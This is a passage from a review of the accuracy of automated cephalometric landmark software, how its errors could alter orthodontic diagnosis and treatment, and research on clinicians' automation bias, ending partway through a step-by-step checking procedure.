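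For the patient with an ANB of 2°, other tests of WebCeph give a similar or higher chance of a Class II reading. The chance is 30% in the test by Duran and colleagues, 35% in the one by Çoban and colleagues and 39% in the one by Gupta and colleagues. These figures are calculated from the averages and standard deviations that Assiri and colleagues list.

The 2026 limits from Azari-Mehr and colleagues, −5.38° to 6.02° for software minus expert, give a chance of 28%. This is close to 27% largely by coincidence, since their average error is much smaller than Lee and colleagues' and their scatter is about twice as large. The scatter figure also looks like a copying error. If their ICC of 0.10 for ANB is correct, the standard deviation should be about 4.0° rather than 2.9°, and the chance rises to about 34%. The average is doubtful too, because the expert's mean SNA minus mean SNB is 6.0°, but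 the paper gives a mean ANB of 5.5°. The 2023 limits are therefore the better basis for the calculation.

A preprint by Kotula, Konarzewski and colleagues (2026), *YOLO-Based Automated Cephalometric Landmark Detection Achieves Expert-Level Skeletal Classification*, reports a more favourable result. The best of the networks they trained placed S, N, A and B an average of 3.1 mm from the experts' positions. The skeletal class still matched in 126 of 130 comparisons (97%). All four mismatches were Class II patients whom the software put in Class I, and their expert ANB values, like the girl's, lay between 4.1° and 5.0°. But the 130 comparisons come from running only 11 test images through several networks, and two captions contain reminders to replace placeholder data before submission. The clustering of mistakes near the cut-off is believable because it follows from the arithmetic, but the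 agreement rate needs much better evidence.

CephX also overestimated a vertical measurement, the angle between the lower border of the jaw and the S–N line, by an average of 5.1°. Lee and colleagues classified patients by this angle and counted 27° to 37° as normal. With an error of that size, a 33° angle would be measured as about 38°, and the patient would appear to have a steep jaw, which can lead an orthodontist to avoid treatments that lengthen the face.

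### A Class III child read as Class I

An ANB that is too high exaggerates a Class II problem but hides a Class III one. In Çoban and colleagues' study, WebCeph read ANB 2.5° too high on average in Class III patients, compared with about 1.5° in the whole sample. The mean ANB of Class III patients in Lee and colleagues' study was −1.4°. Adding WebCeph's 2.5° error gives 1.1°, which is in the Class I range.

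Bor and colleagues found a shift of only 1.5° in their 40 Class III patients, hardly more than in the other classes, so it is unclear whether WebCeph does worse in Class III. Even a 1.5° shift would bring the average patient to 0.1°, just inside Class I.

Suppose the patient is a nine-year-old boy whose upper jaw is too far back. His orthodontist could offer a facemask, an appliance worn outside the mouth that pulls the upper jaw forward and generally works best in younger children. The problem is usually visible in the bite, because the lower front teeth close in front of the upper ones. But in some children the upper incisors have tipped forward and the lower ones back, so the teeth almost meet normally even though the jaws don't match.

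With a reading of 1°, the boy's orthodontist might wrongly attribute the problem to his teeth, tip the upper incisors further forward and miss the best years for a facemask. The boy would then lose a chance of avoiding surgery, though some children who wear a facemask still need surgery later.

### Lower incisors and the decision to extract

Orthodontists can often make room for crowded teeth by tipping the incisors forward. If the lower incisors already lean too far forward, extracting premolars becomes more attractive because it makes room to bring them back. An error in IMPA, the tilt of the lower incisors, can therefore shift the decision toward or away from extraction.

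If an incisor 22 mm long tips around the end of its root, each degree moves the biting edge by 22 × sin 1°, or about 0.4 mm. Moving the front teeth back by 1 mm uses about 1 mm of space on each side of the dental arch, so each degree of measurement error changes the estimated space requirement by roughly 0.8 mm in total.

Gürler and colleagues found that WebCeph's IMPA was on average 3.9° higher than the clinician's measurement in Dolphin and 2.7° higher than the hand measurement. If the Dolphin value was right, an orthodontist who relied on WebCeph to plan bringing the incisors back to the norm would overestimate the space needed by about 3 mm. In a patient who is already 4 mm short because of crowding, the apparent shortage would become 7 mm, about the width of a premolar, which could turn a borderline case into an extraction case.

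In a study included in Assiri and colleagues' review, Yassir and colleagues found the opposite error. WebCeph measured the angle 7.4° too low on average, which would lead an orthodontist to underestimate the space needed by almost 6 mm. The orthodontist might then decide against extraction and push incisors that already lean forward further towards the thin bone and gum in front of them.

In that study, correcting the landmarks brought the averages for SNA, SNB and ANB to within 0.1° of the reference, but the error in the incisor angle grew to 8.4°. This is probably because the software and the reference drew the lower border of the jaw differently, and a clinician can't remove a difference in definition by moving a misplaced point. Meriç and Naoumova had a similar problem with CephX, where the two methods also defined the lower border differently. Their measurements of its slope differed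 by 6.5° before correction and 4.9° after it.

These calculations probably overstate how much IMPA influences real decisions. Few orthodontists would extract teeth because of one angle alone, and the lips, the gums and the amount of crowding may all be reasons not to extract.

### Surgery or tooth movement alone

No single ANB value shows whether an adult needs jaw surgery or whether moving the teeth to disguise the jaw discrepancy is enough. The review *New Sagittal and Vertical Cephalometric Analysis Methods* describes a correct analysis as particularly important in borderline cases, when the orthodontist is considering extraction or surgery.

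If a man has an ANB of 6° and a Wits appraisal of 4 mm, WebCeph could make surgery look easier to justify. In Gürler and colleagues' study, its values were higher than manual tracing by an average of 0.9° and 2.5 mm, and errors of that size would raise his measurements to 6.9° and 6.5 mm. Both measurements depend on the same points A and B, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. If the software places A too far forward, both increase. Lee and colleagues also found that WebCeph overestimated both, by 1.1° and 1.4 mm.

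In a Class III patient, the same error makes surgery look less necessary. This can harm the patient because treatment with surgery and treatment without it often require opposite tooth movements. To disguise the jaw relationship without surgery, the orthodontist tips the lower incisors back, sometimes after extracting lower premolars. Before surgery, the orthodontist usually tips them forward to a normal angle, and any extractions are more likely to be in the upper jaw. A patient who starts treatment without surgery and later needs it must have the tooth movements reversed, and may have had the wrong teeth extracted.

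A patient referred for surgery will normally see a surgeon and have further records taken, so someone has a good chance of noticing a measurement error before the operation. If the error makes a referral seem unnecessary, the patient doesn't get these checks.

### How much the other records protect patients

In all these examples, the orthodontist acts on the measurement. Real plans also depend on the patient's other records, and several studies suggest that the cephalogram often adds little to them.

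In *Value-addition of lateral cephalometric radiographs in orthodontic diagnosis and treatment planning*, Dinesh, Mutalik and colleagues (2020) gave seven assessors the records of 100 patients in two rounds, six weeks apart, and concluded that the cephalogram had no clinically significant impact on diagnosis or planning. In *Influence of lateral cephalometric radiography in orthodontic diagnosis and treatment planning*, Durão, Alqerban and colleagues (2014) asked ten orthodontists to plan treatment for 43 patients with and without the image. According to Izzetti and colleagues, the image had minimal impact on the final decision in most cases. The clinical practice guideline *Orthodontic radiology* also describes records other than the cephalogram as apparently sufficient for planning, although some cases merit one.

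Many measurement errors are therefore probably harmless, especially in patients whose face, bite and models all point to the same diagnosis.

But these experiments compared having a cephalogram with not having one, rather than a correct measurement with a wrong one. A correct cephalogram will often confirm what the orthodontist has already seen, so the plan stays the same. A wrong measurement may contradict what the orthodontist has seen, and the experiments don't show whether the orthodontist would then believe the measurement or their own observations.

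The evidence is also thin. *Validity of 2D lateral cephalometry in orthodontics*, a systematic review, found seven studies of how cephalometry contributes to planning and rated the evidence in six of them as low. One of the six had only six patients. Readers of Dinesh and colleagues' paper objected in *Letters From Our Readers* that a cephalogram helps to quantify a jaw discrepancy even when a clinician can diagnose it without one. Dinesh and colleagues replied under the same title that they agreed. Their main aim had been to make clinicians weigh the benefit of the X-ray against the radiation.

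Checking a measurement against the patient's face is a less dependable safeguard than it seems. *Lateral Cephalometric Analysis and Facial Profile Analysis Usually Determine a Different Anterior-Posterior*, a short evidence summary from UTHSCSA, a university health centre in Texas, concludes that the profile and the cephalogram usually lead to different front-to-back diagnoses. Its best evidence is a study of 51 adults. If that conclusion is right, orthodontists will see mismatches between face and measurement so often that they won't take another one as a sign of a software error.

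The other records give the least protection against a measurement error when they are inconclusive, as they are for the girl, the boy whose tipped incisors hide a Class III jaw relationship, and adults on the border between surgery and tooth movement. An orthodontist is most likely to rely on the measurement in these cases, where a small error can change the treatment plan.

Patients of less experienced practitioners are probably also at greater risk, because these practitioners have less clinical judgement to help them recognise a wrong measurement. *Clear Aligner Treatment in Denmark*, a survey of patients and dental practitioners, cites advice to take a cephalogram before treatment, especially if the practitioner has little orthodontic experience. This is because aligners can correct some problems caused by the teeth but not similar-looking ones caused by the jaws.

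It is still unclear how often errors by automated software have changed a treatment plan. Assiri and colleagues extracted measurements, timings and, in a few cases, diagnostic categories from their 20 studies, but no treatment plans or patient outcomes. The 27% calculated above is therefore the chance of a wrong label, and the chance of wrong treatment is presumably lower. A direct test would give orthodontists the same patients' records twice, once with the software's uncorrected measurements and once with an expert's, and count how many plans changed.

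## Why clinicians accept wrong measurements

Orthodontists have to decide which to believe when a software measurement conflicts with their own impression of the patient. Experiments in other branches of medicine, mostly with radiologists reading mammograms, show that clinicians often accept incorrect software output, sometimes in cases they got right without it. There is much less research on cephalometric landmarks, and one experiment found the opposite problem: students made little use of software that was better than they were.

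### Following, missing and anchoring

Suppose the 13-year-old girl's true ANB is 4.9°, but the software puts point A 2 mm too far forward and reports 6.9°. Her orthodontist follows a wrong output if they plan treatment around 6.9° even though the image shows that point A is in the wrong place.

An orthodontist can also miss something because the software doesn't flag it. A program that only marks landmarks and calculates angles won't flag a canine stuck in the bone above the incisor roots. Someone who would have noticed the tooth on an unmarked X-ray may overlook it on one that already has a complete set of points and measurements. Automation bias includes both following a wrong output and missing what the output leaves out.

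In anchoring, by contrast, the clinician notices the error but doesn't correct it fully. The girl's orthodontist sees that point A is too far forward and drags it back, but only by 1 mm, so ANB is still about 1° too high. Anchoring doesn't require software either, since a colleague's tracing could have the same effect. It is hard to detect afterwards because the clinic's records will show that the orthodontist reviewed and moved the landmark.

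### Cancers that the software missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when software misses something. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with Lunit, a commercial program that marks suspicious areas and scores them from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately chose many cases in which the program failed. It missed the cancer in 14, marked healthy tissue in another 14, and was right about the remaining 32, of which 26 were cancers.

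For the 14 cancers that the program missed, the median share that readers detected fell from 71% when they worked unaided to 39% when they used the program.

The readers also searched these images slightly less, making 0.44 fixations (brief pauses of the eye on one spot) per second instead of 0.47. Taib and colleagues, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), attribute the undetected cancers to reduced search effort. But a 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain why readers missed almost half the cancers they had found before. They probably also judged what they saw differently, and worried less about a faint shadow when the program had not marked it.

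The results for healthy women fit this explanation. When the program marked healthy tissue, readers' median specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. Readers who had become more reluctant to recall anyone would have produced both results, although Hall takes the rise as a sign that radiologists are suitably sceptical of false alarms. Low scores may also have reassured readers. In one example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the program gave areas of a normal mammogram scores of 10% and 35%, and the number of readers who wrongly marked something fell from six to two. Every reader did the unaided round first, so other changes over the six weeks could also have contributed.

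Software can improve clinicians' average results and still make them worse in the cases it gets wrong. The study doesn't show that radiologists do worse with AI overall, because its program failed on the selected cases much more often than real programs do. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 women in which readers supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two people.

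### Suggestions that were wrong

An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested wrong suggestions instead of missing ones. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. For each mammogram they saw a category that supposedly came from a new AI system. The researchers had in fact chosen the categories themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system look credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

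| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls are measured against reading with correct suggestions, not unaided reading, so they combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones. The radiologists also knew that their answers would not affect a patient. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does so at work.

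AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a newer test by Pesapane and colleagues. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first unaided and then, at least a month later, with AI suggestions. The researchers shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. In half of these altered cases, the radiologists saw the suggestion before deciding for themselves, and they agreed with it 36.1% of the time (65 of 180 readings). Some of that agreement may be coincidence, because radiologists can be one category off without AI.

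In the other half, the radiologists recorded their own reading before seeing the suggestion. They changed a correct reading to match the wrong suggestion in 33.9% of cases (61 of 180). The researchers call this anchoring, although that term usually means staying close to a first judgment, and these radiologists abandoned theirs. Reading first lowered the rate of biased decisions by only about two percentage points. This gives little support to the common advice, repeated by the researchers, to form an opinion before looking at the software's.

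A clinician's first reading may still be useful because it leaves a record of any disagreement with the software, but it doesn't ensure that the clinician will trust their own judgement over the software's.

### Why wrong outputs are persuasive

People may tend to take advice from any source that seems competent. Sánchez describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. Several features of software could strengthen this tendency.

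One reason clinicians accept wrong measurements is that they have already seen a run of correct ones. Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct outputs to build trust, and an orthodontist can easily see a longer run by chance. In the test by Lee and colleagues, AudaxCeph's ANB was more than 2° off in about one patient in 50. An orthodontist who carefully checked the first 20 patients would have a two-in-three chance of finding no error that large (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Most orthodontists don't remeasure 20 patients by hand, so even more frequent errors can go unnoticed. A program that makes the same error every time can also look reliable.

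Software also changes where clinicians look. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports an eye-tracking study in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms and focused more on suspicious areas when they had AI support. Their reading time and sensitivity were similar with and without it. This focus is efficient as long as the software marks the right areas, but it makes an unmarked problem easier to miss. On a cephalogram, the marked points could draw an orthodontist's attention away from the jaw joint, the airway or the roots between them.

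Clinicians may then feel more certain without having looked again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their answers after seeing the AI's. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When they changed the BI-RADS category, their reasons were more mixed, and sometimes the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, warns that radiologists cannot feel automation bias the way they can feel tiredness.

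Time pressure is a plausible cause, since checking every point takes up some of the time the AI saves, but there is little direct evidence for it. Pesapane and colleagues suggest that radiologists may rely on mental shortcuts when rushed, but their experiment compared kinds of AI support and did not compare rushed readers with unrushed ones.

Errors can also go unnoticed when two people each rely on the other to catch them. If an assistant uploads the X-ray and the orthodontist sees only the finished table of angles, the assistant may assume that the orthodontist will check the landmarks, while the orthodontist assumes that the assistant would have reported a bad tracing. Dratsch recommends making users feel accountable for their own decisions, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*. That is sensible advice, but the experiment did not test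 it.

### Experience helps, but not enough

The very experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment did better than the others when the suggestion was wrong, but still misjudged more than half of those mammograms. In Pesapane and colleagues' study, the least experienced radiologists followed a wrong suggestion shown first in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. Each group had only two radiologists, so one unusually trusting person could account for the gap.

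A somewhat larger simulation found a clearer benefit from training. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents chose the correct next step in 84.0% of cases when the AI's estimate of cancer risk was right and 67.3% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell markedly among residents early in their training but stayed stable among advanced ones, so even a few years of training may protect against some kinds of bad advice. This is a concern for general dentists who offer orthodontic treatment, because the dentists with the most reason to buy software that reads cephalograms are those with the least practice reading them.

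Experienced clinicians might also lose skill once they start using AI. Sánchez reviews a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who look for growths called adenomas in the bowel. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. Different patients or seasonal changes could explain the fall, and one before-and-after study doesn't show that orthodontists will forget how to trace. But an orthodontist who only adjusts the software's points gets less practice at finding them on an unmarked image.

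### Training in the use of AI

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025 preprint). The physicians worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult advice from a large language model. For one group, the researchers put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered advice.

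The trial can't show whether training works, because every participant had been trained. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial does show that 20 hours of general instruction doesn't make physicians immune to automation bias. Narrower training might work better for orthodontists, for instance if it showed them real tracings with a misplaced porion or incisor root, but that is speculation.

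### Explanations and heatmaps

Some medical software is designed to explain its answers by colouring the parts of the image that influenced them most. These explanatory heatmaps differ from the ones landmark programs use to find a point. On a mammogram, for example, an explanatory heatmap shows which area contributed to a rating of "suspicious", but not whether the rating is right.

When Pesapane and colleagues added explanatory heatmaps in a final round, the radiologists followed fewer wrong suggestions. The rate fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when they saw the suggestion first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when they saw it second. These figures may overstate the effect of the heatmaps, because the heatmap round always came last, after the radiologists had seen the same mammograms twice and had more practice with the software. The researchers' statistical model also gives a smaller effect, with an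 adjusted odds ratio of 0.56, which would lower a rate of 36% to roughly 24% rather than 18%.

Other experiments found less benefit, though they tested slightly different things. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The experiment measured overall accuracy, so the heatmap might have helped in the few cases where the AI was wrong without changing the average much.

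The effect of an explanation may also depend on who receives it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that annotations on chest X-rays helped internal medicine and emergency physicians significantly, but radiologists only slightly. This fits Pesapane and colleagues' finding that heatmaps helped junior radiologists most.

Sánchez is more sceptical and argues that a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping clinicians tell right answers from wrong ones. On balance, the evidence suggests that explanations sometimes help, but not reliably enough to replace checking the image.

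Landmark software already shows the orthodontist where it placed each point, so an explanatory heatmap would probably add little. The uncertainty regions that Jonkers and colleagues propose would probably be more useful, but the mammography experiments don't test whether clinicians would act on them.

### An orthodontist correcting landmarks

In *Accuracy of automated analysis in cephalometry* (2024), Bagdy-Bálint, Szabó and colleagues studied a situation closer to the orthodontist's. At Semmelweis University in Budapest, they tested four versions of Ceph Assistant, trained on 400, 800, 1,200 and 1,600 cephalograms. Each version placed 48 landmarks on the same 78 images, and an orthodontist with ten years' experience then corrected the landmarks.

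The corrected landmarks were on average 1.36 to 2.04 mm from the software's, depending on the version. When the same orthodontist and a colleague each traced the images by hand, their landmarks were 2.02 mm apart. The researchers suspected that the software's positions had influenced the corrections, but they describe the results as "still medically correct" and closer to the gold standard than manual tracing.

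That last claim is circular. The gold standard was the average of the orthodontist's four corrected tracings, one for each version of the software. If the corrections were biased towards the software's positions, the gold standard was too. The researchers also present the small distance between the software's points and the corrected ones as evidence that the software is more consistent than two people. But the two people worked independently, whereas the corrections started from the software's points. The paper lists the software's maker, Ceph Assistant Ltd., among its authors' affiliations but declares no conflict of interest.

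The short distance doesn't prove anchoring either, because good software needs few corrections. The figures for individual landmarks are more suggestive. With the version trained on 1,600 images, the corrected pogonion (the most forward point of the chin) was on average only 0.31 mm from the software's point, but the software's point was 1.96 mm from the average of the four corrected positions. The corrected pogonion was therefore, on average, at least 1.65 mm from the average of the same orthodontist's placements across all four sessions. For point A, the same subtraction gives at least 1.05 mm.

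An orthodontist with a firm idea of where pogonion belongs should have put it in nearly the same place each time, wherever the software started. Instead, the position seems to have varied between sessions while staying very close to the software's in the last session, which is what anchoring would look like. The tracings from different sessions may also not have lined up properly, since the points used to set the scale, which should be easy to place, were 1.6 to 1.9 mm from their own averages too.

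Correcting the software's points was also quick, taking between 104 and 167 seconds per image on average, compared with a little over five minutes for tracing by hand. The faster average works out to about two seconds per landmark, and less for those left in place, because dragging the others takes time. These times don't show whether the orthodontist looked at each point briefly and rightly approved it, or hardly looked at some of them.

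### Students who ignored better answers

In *Effectiveness of Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Cephalometric Landmark Detection*, Le, Kang and colleagues (2022) found almost the reverse problem. Twenty final-year dental students marked 41 landmarks on ten cephalograms of children and adolescents. A week later they marked the same images again, in a different order, with the AI's answers on a separate display. The researchers didn't tell them they had seen the images before.

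| Who placed the landmarks | Within 2 mm of the reference | Average distance from the reference | Classifications matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 47.4% | 3.72 mm | 61.3% |
| Students with AI | 52.7% | 3.14 mm | 69.7% |
| AI alone | 73.2% | 1.89 mm | 83.8% |

The share of landmarks placed within 2 mm was almost 26 percentage points higher for the AI than for the students working alone. When they could see the AI's answers, the students made up only about a fifth of that difference. This may overstate how much they used the AI, because no group repeated the task without it and some students may have improved with practice. The improvement in classification was not statistically significant.

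The students would have done better by copying every answer, but they had no way of knowing that, and copying took effort. They had to find a point on one display and place it on another. The orthodontist in Budapest saw the software's points already on the image and could accept them by doing nothing. In both experiments, people mostly kept whatever took less effort to keep. If effort explains the difference, the screen layout may affect how far clinicians rely on software as much as their opinion of it does. This is a guess, because the two studies also differed in their participants and software.

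Physicians have made similarly poor use of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 while they worked through difficult written cases. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, but they didn't test either explanation.

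Under-use matters because simply telling clinicians to distrust software is likely to cause it. More distrust would have made the students' tracings worse. Clinicians need to know when to overrule the software, and general suspicion or confidence doesn't give them that knowledge.

### How much of this applies to landmark checking

Other professions also have to rely on the mammography experiments. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, acknowledges that its evidence on automation bias comes from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology, and that applying it to ultrasound is an extrapolation. Applying such evidence to cephalograms requires the same caution.

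Orthodontists may do better than the radiologists did, because checking whether a dot sits on the tip of an incisor takes a moment, whereas deciding whether a shadow is cancer means making the whole diagnosis again. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps most when clinicians can check its output with little effort. An orthodontist who looks at the image should easily notice an error like the worst one in El Merouani-Drissi and colleagues' study, where WebCeph put a landmark almost 23 mm from the experts' position.

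Clinicians are more likely to accept small errors, especially at points such as gonion, where a dot looks plausible anywhere along several millimetres of the jaw. Experts also disagree about where such points lie, so an orthodontist who would have chosen a slightly different position has little reason to insist on it. Most of the errors accepted because of automation bias are therefore likely to be a few millimetres in size. At point A, an error of that size is enough to change ANB by several degrees.

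A common objection to the mammography experiments, that the AI was wrong far more often than in real use, is also weaker for orthodontic software. The AI erred in 30% of its suggestions in both the 2023 experiment and Pesapane and colleagues' study. In El Merouani-Drissi and colleagues' test, more than half of WebCeph's landmarks were over 2 mm from the experts' positions. Many of those errors would not affect treatment, but an orthodontist using such a program would see questionable points on nearly every image.

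Neither Bagdy-Bálint and colleagues nor Le and colleagues deliberately misplaced any landmarks, so their results can't show how often clinicians accept a wrong one. An experiment could measure this by giving orthodontists the same cephalograms to correct, with point A shifted 3 mm forward for half of the orthodontists and 3 mm back for the other half. Without anchoring, both groups' corrected positions would have the same average. If the two averages were still 2 mm apart, the orthodontists would have removed only two-thirds of the original 6 mm difference. In a patient like the girl, ANB would then differ by about 2° between the groups solely because of where the software had put the point.

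## Checking an automated cephalometric tracing, step by step

Orthodontists find it hard to judge an image independently once they have seen the software's landmarks and angles, so the eight steps below start with the image and the patient and leave the measurements until later. Only landmark correction is marked "tested" in its heading, which means researchers have measured its effect on cephalograms. The other steps are marked "reasoned" because they follow from geometry, known software errors or experiments in other fields. No study has tested the whole procedure.

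### Step 1. Patient, head position and image quality (reasoned)

A neat tracing can still come from the wrong patient's X-ray. Besides checking the name and date, the orthodontist should confirm that the X-ray matches the patient on a detail that a clerical error wouldn't change, such as a filling, a missing molar or the number of erupted teeth.

In a fairly symmetrical patient whose head was straight, the left and right outlines of the lower jaw almost coincide. If they lie several millimetres apart, the head was probably turned or tilted, and moving landmarks won't correct the distortion. The results of *Influence of head positioning errors* were too mixed to give a cut-off for rejecting an image, so the decision is left to the clinician's judgement.

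The teeth should also be together. If the mouth is slightly open, point B moves down and back, and ANB comes out too high even with every landmark in the right place. The simplest check is to compare the overjet, the horizontal gap between the upper and lower front teeth, on the X-ray and in the mouth. If the two differ by more than a millimetre or two, the patient was probably not biting normally when the X-ray was taken.

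Poor images are common. Bagdy-Bálint and colleagues graded 78 randomly selected cephalograms from 1 to 5 for how well an examiner could assess them. Only 17 scored 4 or 5. Another 42 had blurred double outlines, possibly because the patient had moved, and 19 were worse. If the orthodontist can't find a landmark on the image, the software's placement is also a guess, and any measurement that uses it should not be used in the plan. A repeat X-ray is worth the radiation only if the decision depends on that measurement.

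### Step 2. Scale (reasoned)

A tracing with the wrong scale can look normal because scale doesn't affect the angles. *THERE* (Zese, De Maio and Cremonini, 2025) describes a free web tool in which the user has to set the scale before correcting any landmarks. Other programs detect the ruler automatically. Ceph Assistant does this with two calibration points, and the orthodontist in Budapest moved them by an average of 0.6 mm and 1.2 mm when correcting the output of its best-trained version.

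The orthodontist should measure the ruler in the image with the software's own distance tool. If a 40 mm segment doesn't measure 40 mm, the scale is wrong. The distance from S to N is a second check. It averaged about 65 mm in Gürler and colleagues' calibrated tracings, with a standard deviation of 2 to 3 mm, so a value of 72 mm could mean that the software hasn't corrected for the usual enlargement. Short distances change too little to reveal this error.

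*Artificial Intelligence-Supported and App-Aided Cephalometric Analysis* (Koz and Uslu-Akcam, 2025) found good agreement between WebCeph and hand tracing on most measurements but not on the S–N distance. Assiri and colleagues list the ICC for S–N as 0.22, compared with 0.88 for SNB. Scale errors in some images would produce that pattern. But S–N varies little between patients, which by itself lowers the ICC, so the low value only hints at scale errors.

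### Step 3. A provisional diagnosis before the numbers (reasoned)

Before opening the measurements, the orthodontist examines the face, bite and photographs and writes a short note. It should cover how the jaws relate, whether the face is long or short, how the front teeth lean, the likely treatment and how confident the orthodontist is in these judgements. A rough estimate of ANB, such as "3° to 6°", makes the note easier to compare with the software's value.

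Judging by Pesapane and colleagues' mammography experiment, writing a note before seeing the software's results won't do much to stop the orthodontist from following a wrong measurement. The note is still worth a minute, because without it the orthodontist can easily misremember having agreed with the software all along. If the notes never conflict with the software over several dozen patients, they are probably too vague or written after the orthodontist has seen the results.

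### Step 4. Landmarks at full magnification (tested)

The orthodontist should check landmarks on the original image, enlarged until the edge of the bone is clear, because the network may have worked from a much coarser copy. Bagdy-Bálint and colleagues reduced images of 2,485 × 2,232 pixels to 512 × 512, so each pixel in the copy covered more than four original pixels in each direction.

The treatment decision determines which landmarks to check first. If the question is about the jaws, check N, A and B first, because ANB depends only on them. If it is about extractions, the tips and root ends of the incisors come first, followed by the points that define the lower border of the mandible. Sella should still be checked, because ANB doesn't use it and can be normal even when sella is misplaced.

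Some errors have a typical direction. In *Accuracy of cephalometric landmark identification on artificial intelligence-based software*, WebCeph and CephNinja placed porion, basion, gonion and the incisor root ends too far back and too high. Panesar, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Precision and Accuracy Assessment of Cephalometric Analyses*, concluded from the pattern of errors that another program, CEFBOT, also placed gonion too high. Zese and colleagues explain that incisors are particularly difficult because the root ends of young teeth may still be open and crowded teeth are harder to tell apart.

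If gonion is placed 3 mm too high, a lower border 69 mm long tilts by about 2.5°, which raises FMA and lowers IMPA by that amount. If porion is also too high, the Frankfort line, which runs from porion to the lower edge of the eye socket, tilts as well and brings FMA back towards its true value. FMA can therefore look normal when both points are misplaced, even though IMPA is still wrong.

To limit anchoring, the orthodontist can hide the software's points, find the decisive landmarks on the bare image, and then show the points again. Hiding the table of measurements at this stage also removes the temptation to move a point until the angle looks right. Both precautions take little effort, but no experiment has shown that they work on cephalograms.

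A clinician's pattern of corrections can show whether they are checking the tracing. With the best version of Ceph Assistant, the orthodontist in Budapest moved basion by an average of 3.4 mm and condylion, the top of the jaw joint, by 2.9 mm, but N and S by less than 1 mm. A clinician who never moves gonion or a root end is probably approving those points without checking them.

### Step 5. Definitions of planes and norms (reasoned)

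Two programs can use the same name for different points. In THERE, "GN" is the lowest point of the chin. Most programs label that point menton and mark gnathion separately, slightly further forward and up. A lower border drawn from gonion to gnathion is flatter than one drawn to menton, so the choice of point changes the jaw's measured slope and the IMPA.

The orthodontist should display the software's lines on the image, note which points each line passes through, and check whether the printed norm uses the same line. This takes a few minutes and is needed once for each product and analysis, and again after an update, but not for every patient. If the lines don't match, the angle is usually off in the same direction in patient after patient, although the landmarks look right. If the clinic can't find the line's definition, it should ignore the printed norm for that angle.

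The clinic should also choose its cut-offs before looking at a patient, because an orthodontist who switches between conventions can find one to support almost any plan for a borderline patient.

### Step 6. Consistency with other measurements and with the patient (reasoned)

Some checks are simple arithmetic. SNA minus SNB should equal ANB, apart from rounding. The two incisors, the Frankfort line and the lower border of the jaw also form a four-sided figure, so their angles have to add up to 360°:

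U1–FH + interincisal angle + IMPA + FMA = 360°

U1–FH is the angle between the upper incisor and the Frankfort line. The four angles should also sum to 360° when each is averaged across patients. In Gürler and colleagues' study, the averages sum to 359.9° for Dolphin and 359.8° for corrected WebCeph, both practically 360°. The hand tracings sum to 357.2°, perhaps because of small errors with the protractor. Fully automatic WebCeph sums to 362.2°. A program that calculates all four angles from the same lines shouldn't be 2° out, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. In a single patient, a sum more than half a degree from 360° suggests that the program draws one of the lines in two different ways, or that someone copied a value wrongly.

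Arithmetic can't reveal a misplaced landmark, though. If A is too far forward, SNA and ANB are both too high but still consistent with each other. To catch this error, the orthodontist needs evidence from outside the tracing, such as the overjet measured in the mouth, the models, the photographs and the note from step 3. The Wits appraisal is a partial check. If it is normal but ANB indicates Class II, the position of N is worth rechecking.

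A conflict between the cephalometric measurements and the patient's profile is a reason to re-examine the landmarks, but it doesn't prove that one is misplaced, because the two often disagree even when the tracing is good. If re-examination finds no error, the landmarks should stay where they are. Moving point A until ANB matches the profile would only make the tracing fit what the orthodontist already believed.

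### Step 7. Independent re-tracing (reasoned)

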